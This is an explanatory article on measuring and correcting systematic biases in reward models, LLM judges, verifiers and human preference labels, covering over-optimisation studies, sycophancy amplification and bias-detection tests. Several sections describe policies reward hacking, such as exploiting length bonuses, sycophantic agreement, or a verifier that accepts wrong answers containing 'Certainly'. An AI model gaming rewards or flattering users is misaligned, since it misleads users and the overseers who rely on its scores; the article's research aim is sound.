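# Correcting systematic measurement offsets in reward models and evaluation labels

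## What is a systematic offset, and why does more data not remove it?

A systematic offset is the part of a score's error that repeats in the same direction under the same conditions. For example, if a kitchen scale reads 20 grams heavy, the average of fifty weighings of the same flour is still 20 grams too high. The scores that developers use to train and test language models also have offsets, which papers on the subject usually call biases. Correcting an offset requires estimating its size against a trusted standard and subtracting that amount from the score.

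No instrument reads the quality of a chatbot's answer directly, so developers work with stand-ins, mostly of four kinds.

- Human labels come as ratings or as pairwise preferences. A person gives a draft email to a landlord four stars out of five, or reads two drafts and picks the better one.
- A reward model is a model that developers train on preference labels, so that it gives any response a numerical score. It might give one lentil soup recipe 1.8 and another 0.9.
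- A judge is a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a human, for instance by marking a customer-service reply from 1 to 10.
- A verifier is an automatic check that marks an answer right or wrong. For a maths exercise it can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with an answer key.

Reward models and verifiers also supply the reward for training a language model, which is called the policy. A policy is reward hacking when it earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

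### From preferences to scores

A preference label records only which of two answers someone picked. To get numbers out of such choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the leader's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Each recorded human choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If A leads by 1 point, the penalty is 0.31 if the human picked A and 1.31 if the human picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small.

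The rule uses only differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *Models*, a Stanford textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the same logistic formula for the Rasch model, which scores tests and has a question's difficulty in place of the rival answer. As with degrees Celsius, gaps between values on these scales are meaningful but ratios are not, so the soup recipe with a score of 1.8 is not twice as good as the one with 0.9.

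### The parts of a score

For any of the four instruments, one can write

score = true quality + systematic offset + random error

where the random error varies from one measurement to the next and averages out. Metrology, the science of measurement, makes the same split. Its standard definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organizations agree on measurement terms. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) defines systematic measurement error as the component that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the component that varies unpredictably, and its expected value is generally assumed to be zero. Each of the two equals the total error minus the other.

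The words "or varies in a predictable manner" matter for AI scores because an offset can change from one answer to the next. If a judge adds more points the longer an answer gets, the offset is still systematic, because anyone who knows the length can predict the extra points.

In metrology, JCGM reserves the word "bias" for an estimate of a systematic error, while AI papers mostly use it for the error itself. A workshop on AI in November 2025 ended with a call for terminology that both the metrology and AI communities recognize, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

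"True quality" is the awkward term in the equation, because an error is always relative to some reference. JCGM allows three kinds of reference: a true value, a value measured on a standard of negligible uncertainty, or a conventional value, which is one that people have agreed to use. A draft of the vocabulary's next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), phrases error in terms of reference values generally, with true values as a special case. Careful readers disagree about whether an email to a landlord strikes the right tone, so nobody has a standard of negligible uncertainty for it. Developers therefore use conventional values: they choose a standard, often careful human judgment, and treat the resulting labels as true. These are the reference labels, and the items that carry them form the reference set.

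A standard measurement method can define the quantity it measures, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies its ordinary uncertainty rules to such quantities, as it explains in *Measurand defined by the measurement method*. By analogy, a team can define quality as "the average mark of three trained graders who follow this rubric". This definition is clear and measurable, but it may not match what users need. If the graders overlook the same fault as the judge, comparing their marks with the judge's will not reveal the shared offset.

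### Why averaging does not help

Suppose a team wants to estimate the average quality of a model's answers. Each label has an independent random error with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and every label is also 0.3 too high. The average of n labels then equals the true average plus 0.3 plus the average of the random errors. The typical size of that average error, called the standard error, is 1 divided by the square root of n. It falls from 0.1 with 100 labels to 0.01 with 10,000, but the offset stays at 0.3 because it does not depend on n.

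| Labels | Standard error | Offset | Typical total error | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.30 | practically none |

The typical total error is the square root of the squared standard error plus the squared offset. The offset exceeds the standard error from about 11 labels onward, so increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 only reduces the total error from 0.32 to 0.30.

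The last column shows that collecting more labels is worse than a waste of money, because it makes a team that doesn't know about the offset more confident in a wrong answer. Such a team will report an interval of about two standard errors either side of its average. With 10 labels, this interval is wide enough to contain the true value most of the time, though less often than the nominal 95%. With 10,000 labels, it is narrow and centred on the wrong number.

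Whether an error averages out also depends on what changes from one label to the next. Suppose a team hires five raters from a pool in which rater severity, meaning how much lower one rater scores than others on the same material, has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the five share the work equally, their severities leave an error of about 0.5 divided by the square root of 5, or 0.22, in the overall average. Another thousand labels from the same five people will not reduce this error, but using fifty raters would bring it down to 0.07. If everyone in the pool tends to reward confident prose, however, hiring more of them will not remove that tendency.

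Automated judges make it easier to mistake a precise score for an accurate one, because they are easy to run many times. *Models* points out that one can estimate an AI system's response probabilities by sampling it repeatedly, which is hardly possible with a human test-taker. Running one judge on the same answer a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of its average score. This averages out the run-to-run noise but does not change the judge's offset.

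### What a correction does, and what it costs

According to JCGM, a systematic error and its causes can be known or unknown, and a correction can compensate for a known error. An offset is known, then, once someone has identified that it exists and which feature it depends on. JCGM defines a correction as "compensation for an estimated systematic effect" and says it can be a number to add, a factor to multiply by, or a value from a table.

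The word "estimated" matters in that definition because the team has to work out the figure of 0.3 from noisy data. NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* requires correcting every recognized systematic effect that significantly influences the result, and including the uncertainty of each correction in the uncertainty of the final figure. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

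Suppose the team in the example obtains reference labels for 100 answers. The scores exceed these labels by 0.3 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, so the estimated offset has a standard error of 0.1. The team then averages the scores of 10,000 other answers and subtracts 0.3. The uncertainty of the result is the square root of 0.01² + 0.1², which is 0.1005. Nearly all of it comes from the correction, so the 10,000 scores add almost no precision beyond that of the 100 reference labels. Even so, the correction reduces the typical error from 0.30 to about 0.10.

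This 0.10 describes how far off the correction may plausibly be. NIST warns against confusing it with the error left after correction, which is a single fixed amount, perhaps 0.02 or 0.17, that the team cannot know. An article in the OIML Bulletin (2026), the journal of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, similarly explains that even when all the errors of an "ideal" instrument have been corrected, the uncertainty of the corrections remains.

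Correcting an offset is sometimes not worthwhile. In a worked example from the University of Tartu course *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis*, correcting for systematic effects made one component of uncertainty almost ten times smaller. But according to the course, finding an offset accurately can take a very large effort, and a reasonable effort often leaves it unclear whether there is an offset at all. The team would be in this position with 25 reference labels instead of 100, because its estimate of 0.3 would have a standard error of 0.2, putting it only one and a half standard errors from zero. In such cases, the course recommends leaving the result uncorrected and widening the stated uncertainty until it covers the possible offset.

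### The forms an offset takes

The simplest offset is the same for every item. If a judge marks every essay half a point too high, subtracting half a point from each score corrects the offset.

Other offsets depend on a feature of the response, and length is the standard example. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every extra 100 words, whether or not they improve the answer. A 500-word answer then scores 0.3 higher than an equally good 200-word answer. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this gives the longer answer a 57% chance of winning, when the chance should be 50%. Subtracting the same number from every score can't correct this, because the right amount to subtract depends on the word count.

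An offset can also depend on who produced the answer or who rated it. For example, some raters are more severe than others, and a judge model may score text from its own model family higher than equally good text from another. If the offset differs by rater or author, each one needs a separate correction.

Yes/no labels behave differently, because a verdict of "good" or "bad" cannot be 0.3 too high. It can only be wrong, and the offset comes from being wrong more often in one direction. Two rates describe this. Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that a judge or verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of truly bad items that it rejects. A verifier that compares text character by character, for instance, may reject "1/2" when the answer key has "0.5", which lowers its sensitivity. The share of items accepted works out, on average, as

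accepted share = good share × sensitivity + bad share × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 20% of a weak model's answers are good, the judge correctly accepts 18% of all its answers and wrongly accepts 24%, for a score of 42%. If 80% of a strong model's answers are good, its score is 78%. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but it overrates the weak model by 22 points and underrates the strong one by 2. An offset measured on one model would be badly wrong for the other.

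The true gap between the models is 60 points and the reported gap is 36, which is 0.6 times the true gap. That factor is Youden's J, defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad items equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. When J is above zero, anyone who has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true share from the reported one.

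### Four steps

Every correction takes four steps, illustrated here with the length example. First, the team detects the offset, for example by scoring pairs of answers that have the same content and differ only in wordiness. Second, it estimates the offset's size by checking on the reference set how the gap between score and reference label grows with length, and it records the estimate's standard error. Third, it adjusts the scores, here by subtracting 0.1 for every extra 100 words. Finally, it checks on reference items not used in the estimate whether the gap still grows with length and whether the adjusted scores agree better with the reference labels than the old ones did.

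The last step is easy to skip, but it guards against over-correction, which removes real quality from the score along with the offset. Longer answers are sometimes longer because they contain more useful content. Suppose that scores rise by 0.15 per 100 words, of which 0.05 reflects real merit. A team that looks only at how scores rise with length, without comparing them to reference labels, will subtract the full 0.15. On fresh reference items, long answers would then score 0.05 too low for every extra 100 words.

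## Which offsets change what a model learns, and which cancel out?

Estimating an offset requires reference labels, so it helps to know which offsets affect training. Training mostly compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds the same amount to all the answers to a prompt, the policy learns what it would have learned without the offset. If the reward model adds that amount only to some answers, such as long ones, the policy learns to produce more answers of that kind, and even a small bonus can have a very large effect.

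### What drops out

Suppose a reward model adds an amount c to its score for every answer to a certain prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry rule uses only differences between scores, c cancels:

(score of A + c) − (score of B + c) = score of A − score of B

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preference between them, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, proves the same for rankings of any number of answers. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out, preference labels therefore determine a learned reward only up to an additive constant.

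In policy-gradient training, the policy writes answers, and each update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the average reward for that prompt, it contains c too, and the subtraction removes it. Even without a baseline, c has no effect on average. Writing π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and ∇ for the gradient, the contribution of c to the expected update is

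c × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = c × ∇Σ π(y) = c × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. Without a baseline, c only makes individual updates noisier.

Many developers now use group-normalised training, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and the verifier or reward model scores them. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

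If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The table shows what happens if the reward model adds 0.4 to the rewards of all four answers, or only to those of the two long ones.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with 0.4 added to all | Reward with 0.4 added to long answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
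| Short, right | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +0.56 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.56 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.30 |
| Long, right | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.4 | +1.30 |

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt: a long and a short right answer, each with reward 1, and a long and a short wrong answer, each with reward 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding 0.4 to all four rewards raises the mean to 0.9 but doesn't change the advantages. Adding 0.4 only to the long answers raises their combined advantage from zero to 0.74, so the policy still learns to answer correctly but also learns to write longer answers. If the bonus were above 1, the short right answer would get a negative advantage and the long wrong answer a positive one.

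The damage is greatest when the answers don't differ in quality. If all four are right and the verifier is accurate, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. With the length bonus, the rewards are 1, 1.4, 1 and 1.4, and the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. A bonus of 0.004 would produce almost the same advantages, because the algorithm divides by the spread and the bonus is the only source of spread. So even a tiny offset can supply the whole training signal on prompts that a policy has already mastered.

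Dividing by the spread also cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards in a group, and this can include a bonus that developers add. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges to pick the better of two stories. A correct verdict earned 1 point, plus a bonus point if the judge's majority verdict was right whichever story came first. Within a group, the bonus went either to every correct verdict or to none. When it applied, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 became 2, 0, 0 and 2. The mean and the spread both doubled, so the advantages stayed the same. The bonus therefore gave the judges no separate incentive to be consistent, and Raychev and colleagues do not credit it with any of the improvement they saw.

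### Where a constant still does harm

A constant matters again as soon as someone uses a score on its own or compares scores across prompts.

- **Pass marks.** If a customer-service reply needs 7 out of 10 before it goes out, and the judge marks half a point too high, then a reply worth 6.6 will pass.
- **Filtering.** Suppose a team keeps the top-scoring fifth of its training examples across all prompts. If the reward model adds 0.5 to every answer about cooking, the filtered data will contain too many recipes.
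- **Reported averages.** The constant cancels from the difference between two models that answer the same prompts under the same judge. It doesn't cancel if last year's average came from other prompts or another judge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares reward models of different sizes after shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy's average is zero.

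### Why a small bonus can have a large effect

Developers often keep a policy close to its starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities π(y) have moved from the starting model's probabilities π₀(y). Writing r(y) for the reward of answer y, training looks for the policy that maximises

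Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

while the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

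where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Adding c to every reward multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels here too.

Now suppose that only answers with a certain feature get a bonus b. Their probabilities gain a factor of exp(b/β) relative to all the others. Compared with the same training without the bonus,

odds of the feature = odds without the bonus × exp(b/β)

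With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. If long and short answers are equally good and the starting model writes a long one 1% of the time, the trained policy will write a long one 60% of the time. If it starts at 10%, it will end up at 94%. The factor depends on the ratio of b to β, so with β = 0.5 the same bonus multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

The same formula applies to offsets in human labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if stressful working conditions changed what raters prefer. If a fifth of the labels came from raters under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more soothing of two otherwise equal answers, the soothing answer would win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. A reward model that fit this exactly would score it log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12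 higher. With β = 0.1, its odds would rise by a factor of 3.3, so a policy that began by choosing equally between the two would choose the soothing one 77% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured whether strain has this effect on preference labels.

Some training procedures run in rounds, with each round starting from the policy trained in the previous one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds lead to the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. Two rounds would turn the factor of 148 into about 22,000. In the experiments, however, repeated rounds gave a much better true reward than lowering β, even though the reward model's scores behaved as the formula predicts. The formula describes only the optimum of ideal training, and the path a real run takes can also affect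 the result.

Real offsets are rarely one fixed bonus, because answers with a feature also differ in other ways. Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition. Training makes a trait more common on a prompt if, among the starting model's answers, the trait has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β). When β is large, this roughly means that answers with the trait have a higher average reward. When β is small, a few answers with extreme scores can dominate the covariance, so comparing average rewards can wrongly predict whether the trait becomes more or less common. Moderate training pressure also has little effect on the trait's frequency if the starting model almost never or almost always shows it.

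They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they added a wrong suggestion from the user, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. As n grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Best-of-n can make a trait at most n times as common, whereas the penalty formula has no such fixed limit.

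### Why random flips do less damage

A verifier that gives rewards of 1 and 0 can make mistakes too. Suppose that its mistakes are random, so that every right answer has the same chance of a wrongful rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of a wrongful acceptance. A right answer then earns the sensitivity on average, and a wrong answer earns one minus the specificity. With J for Youden's J, and a true reward of 1 or 0,

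expected reward = (1 − specificity) + J × true reward

A verifier with the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its errors shift the average reward by 0.3 for every answer, so the shift cancels when answers are compared. They also shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers to J, which is 0.6 here. Right answers still rank above wrong ones as long as J is positive, and the ranking reverses if J is negative.

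Group normalisation does not fully undo the shrinkage, because the flips also add to the spread of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the gap in expected advantage between right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are right, the example verifier accepts 60% of all answers, so the standard deviation is 0.49 and the gap is 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. Learning is slower, but in their model it eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. Their training runs on coding tasks switched from improvement to decline around J = 0.

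With a KL penalty, the final result changes as well. Ideal training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β), compared with exp(1/β) for a perfect verifier. If the starting model is right 1% of the time and β is 0.1, training raises that to 80% with the example verifier and 99.6% with a perfect one. Lowering β to 0.06 would close this gap, since only the ratio of J to β matters.

All of this assumes that the mistakes are random. A verifier might instead reject 10% of right answers at random but accept a wrong answer only if it contains the word "Certainly". If 1% of the starting model's wrong answers contain it, the specificity is 0.99 and J is 0.89, which looks excellent. But a wrong answer with the word always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.9 on average. The policy can gain reward by using the word in more of its wrong answers, which lowers the specificity. *Delay, Plateau,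 or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which wrongful acceptances tied to such features could stall training or make it collapse, even when they were rare at the start.

### What happens as optimisation continues

A reward model has many errors of this kind, and most of them are unknown. Gao and colleagues measured their combined effect. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against each one, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

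The smaller model's score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (u − v × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (u − v × log d)

The constants u and v depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = u/(2v) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With u = 1 and v = 0.2, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and returns to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although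 they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Simple random noise cannot explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. The errors must therefore have a different distribution or depend on what the answers are like.

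*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

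Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they show that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once the divergence K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation stops helping and may do harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as much data allows only about twice the divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

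The experiments on the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. For the larger ones, √(log M) fit better in statistical tests. The pattern held when a third of the labels were randomly flipped, though the fit was slightly worse. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

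In both studies the gold model both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so the labels had no systematic offset. The decline came entirely from what the smaller models failed to learn. Human labels can have systematic offsets, and a reward model trained on more of them will reproduce those offsets more closely.

A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately, using a model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the immediate-answer judge reached a higher peak score. With 4-billion-parameter judges, that policy peaked at 961 on the gold model's rating scale, while the policy trained by the reasoning judge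 peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a smaller check with another learned judge was inconclusive. Accuracy on a fixed set measures a judge's errors only on those stories, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones, and the judge's errors on these determine what the policy learns.

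## How are offsets found?

A developer can correct an offset only after identifying the feature it depends on. The most direct tests start from a suspicion, such as that jargon raises a reward model's scores, and check it on answers written for the purpose. Other tests don't require a suspected feature, and some methods search the data for candidates. A search usually finds many features that correlate with high scores, and it is then hard to tell which are offsets and which reflect real quality.

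### Pairs that differ in one feature

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distort the scores of five strong reward models. But a correlation between length and score doesn't show which feature the reward model responds to, because long answers also tend to contain more lists, technical terms and facts. A controlled pair isolates one feature by using two answers to the same question that have the same content but differ in, for example, wordiness.

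Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an answer and rewrote it to strengthen the feature, for instance by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. They paired the two rewrites and left out the original answer because rewriting can also change the wording in other ways, and comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those changes with the effect of the feature.

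Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the reference label. For vagueness, the questions concerned research on language processing, so the researchers did the judging themselves. They then calculated two figures for each feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

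Suppose a model prefers the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 34. The gap in skew is 26 points, which is the systematic part of the disagreement. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree, is at least 26%, but it could be as high as 94% if they prefer the longer answer in different pairs. The disagreements beyond 26% go equally in both directions, so they don't change the gap in skew.

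The example is close to the real result for length. Across four reward models, the average skew was 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon it was 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. The reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, but a team that looked only at the models would have found no bias toward it, because they chose it slightly less than half the time. Structure had the highest skew, with the reward models preferring the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. But people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%, so the preference was hardly an offset relative to these raters.

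For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below the human skew, although the models disagreed with the human majority on 41% of pairs. Three language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. Some of this miscalibration is noise in the human votes, because agreement among the three raters ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, even after the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits.

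Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model that fit even this small preference for jargon as a pure bonus would add log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 to the score of an answer containing it. With a KL weight β of 0.1, that bonus would multiply the odds of jargon by about six.

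On the controlled pairs, the correlation between a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training labels. This is plausible, but they did not compare these models with one trained on other data, so the evidence is only suggestive.

As a further test, they retrained the reward models on counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Between 500 and 1,000 examples per feature were enough to change the scores:

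| Feature | Change in skew, in points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

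The average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But every new example trained the models against the feature, whether or not they had been favouring it too much. They had not been favouring structure or sycophancy too much, and miscalibration on those two features rose, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to over-correction. With 100 pairs per feature, the intervals are too wide to confirm the rise.

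Controlled pairs can mislead even when the suspicion is right, because rewriting seldom changes only one thing. In the paper's example about length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also recommends 30 minutes of aerobic activity a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A preference for the long answer could therefore be a preference for the added information. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reduces a related risk by using rewriting models from three companies, so that the habits of one rewriter cannot explain a result.

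The other weakness is that the measured offset depends on the prompts used, so an average over many kinds of prompts can hide a large offset on one kind. When Wang and colleagues added lists to answers, the score given by Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, rose by an average of 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

### Pairs in which any preference is an error

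A null test needs no human labels because it gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. In the simplest version, the judge sees the same answer twice and may declare a tie, so any other verdict is an error. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call such a verdict dark current, after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

The tests with identical answers separate ordinary text from blank answers, which are empty or contain only spaces. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary answers but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of blank ones. The problem occurred only with blank input, which a developer can filter out before judging. Pooling the results would hide this and suggest that the judge picks a winner between identical answers two-thirds of the time. The finding on blank answers is narrow, because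 the 80 calls repeated just two prompts.

The main study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public set of prompts with better and worse answers. For each item, two judges compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself and with a worse answer of similar length, under both a neutral and a strict instruction. Neither judge ever preferred one copy over the other under either instruction. For each judge and instruction, the true rate of such preferences is therefore below about 2.9% with 95% confidence, if the items behave like independent draws.

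A judge that always declared a tie would get the same perfect result, so the second comparison tests whether a judge can pick the better answer. Usami and colleagues required the lower confidence bound on the success rate to reach 75%. Both judges passed under the neutral instruction, with success rates of 82% and 87%. Under the strict instruction the rates fell to 59% and 79%, and both judges failed, the stronger one by half a percentage point. For the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-32B, ties on these pairs rose from 1 to 67 out of 204, while wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Whether the strict instruction made it a worse judge depends on whether a wrong choice harms the user more than a tie.

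On the same items, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had the opposite result under the neutral instruction. It picked the better answer 89% of the time, but in 2 of 102 cases it preferred one copy to the other. The true rate could therefore be as high as 6%, above the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. They treat this as a lack of evidence that the model is reliable, and two cases are too few to show a cause.

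Comparing identical answers also can't reveal any offset that depends on a feature of the answer. If a judge adds 0.1 for every 100 words, both copies get the same bonus and the judge declares a tie. Even a preference for whichever answer comes first can stay hidden. In a smaller study, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, which had declared a tie on every pair of identical ordinary answers, now picked a winner every time. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it chose the same position in both orders, whichever answer was there.

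Pairs like these are more revealing, but someone must first establish that the two answers are equally good. Usami and colleagues could prove this only for short programs, by running two correct versions on every permitted input. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 such pairs and picked a correct program over a faulty one at least 95% of the time. No such proof exists for essays or advice, and the researchers excluded a set of supposedly equivalent text answers from their results because nobody had checked their equivalence.

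### Searching for features nobody suspected

Automatic methods identify possible offsets without requiring a person to suspect them first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a four-step procedure to search for surface patterns that a text classifier uses as shortcuts.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance "the second sentence contains the word never".
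2. After repairing faulty code and removing duplicates, the program runs every pattern on the data and tests whether it goes with a particular label. A pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on a part held back for checking.
3. The program then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will predict the associated label unusually often here.
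4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops clearly, the classifier was using the pattern.

The test models were BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained here to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns remained after the second step, including known shortcuts such as shared words and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". This made the odds of a "contradiction" label ten times as high, but neither model relied on it. In a check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

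In film reviews, by contrast, none of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test passed the fourth step. These patterns were words strongly associated with positive or negative labels. A word like "wonderful" goes with positive reviews because the label records praise, and a classifier that captures the review's meaning does not need that particular word.

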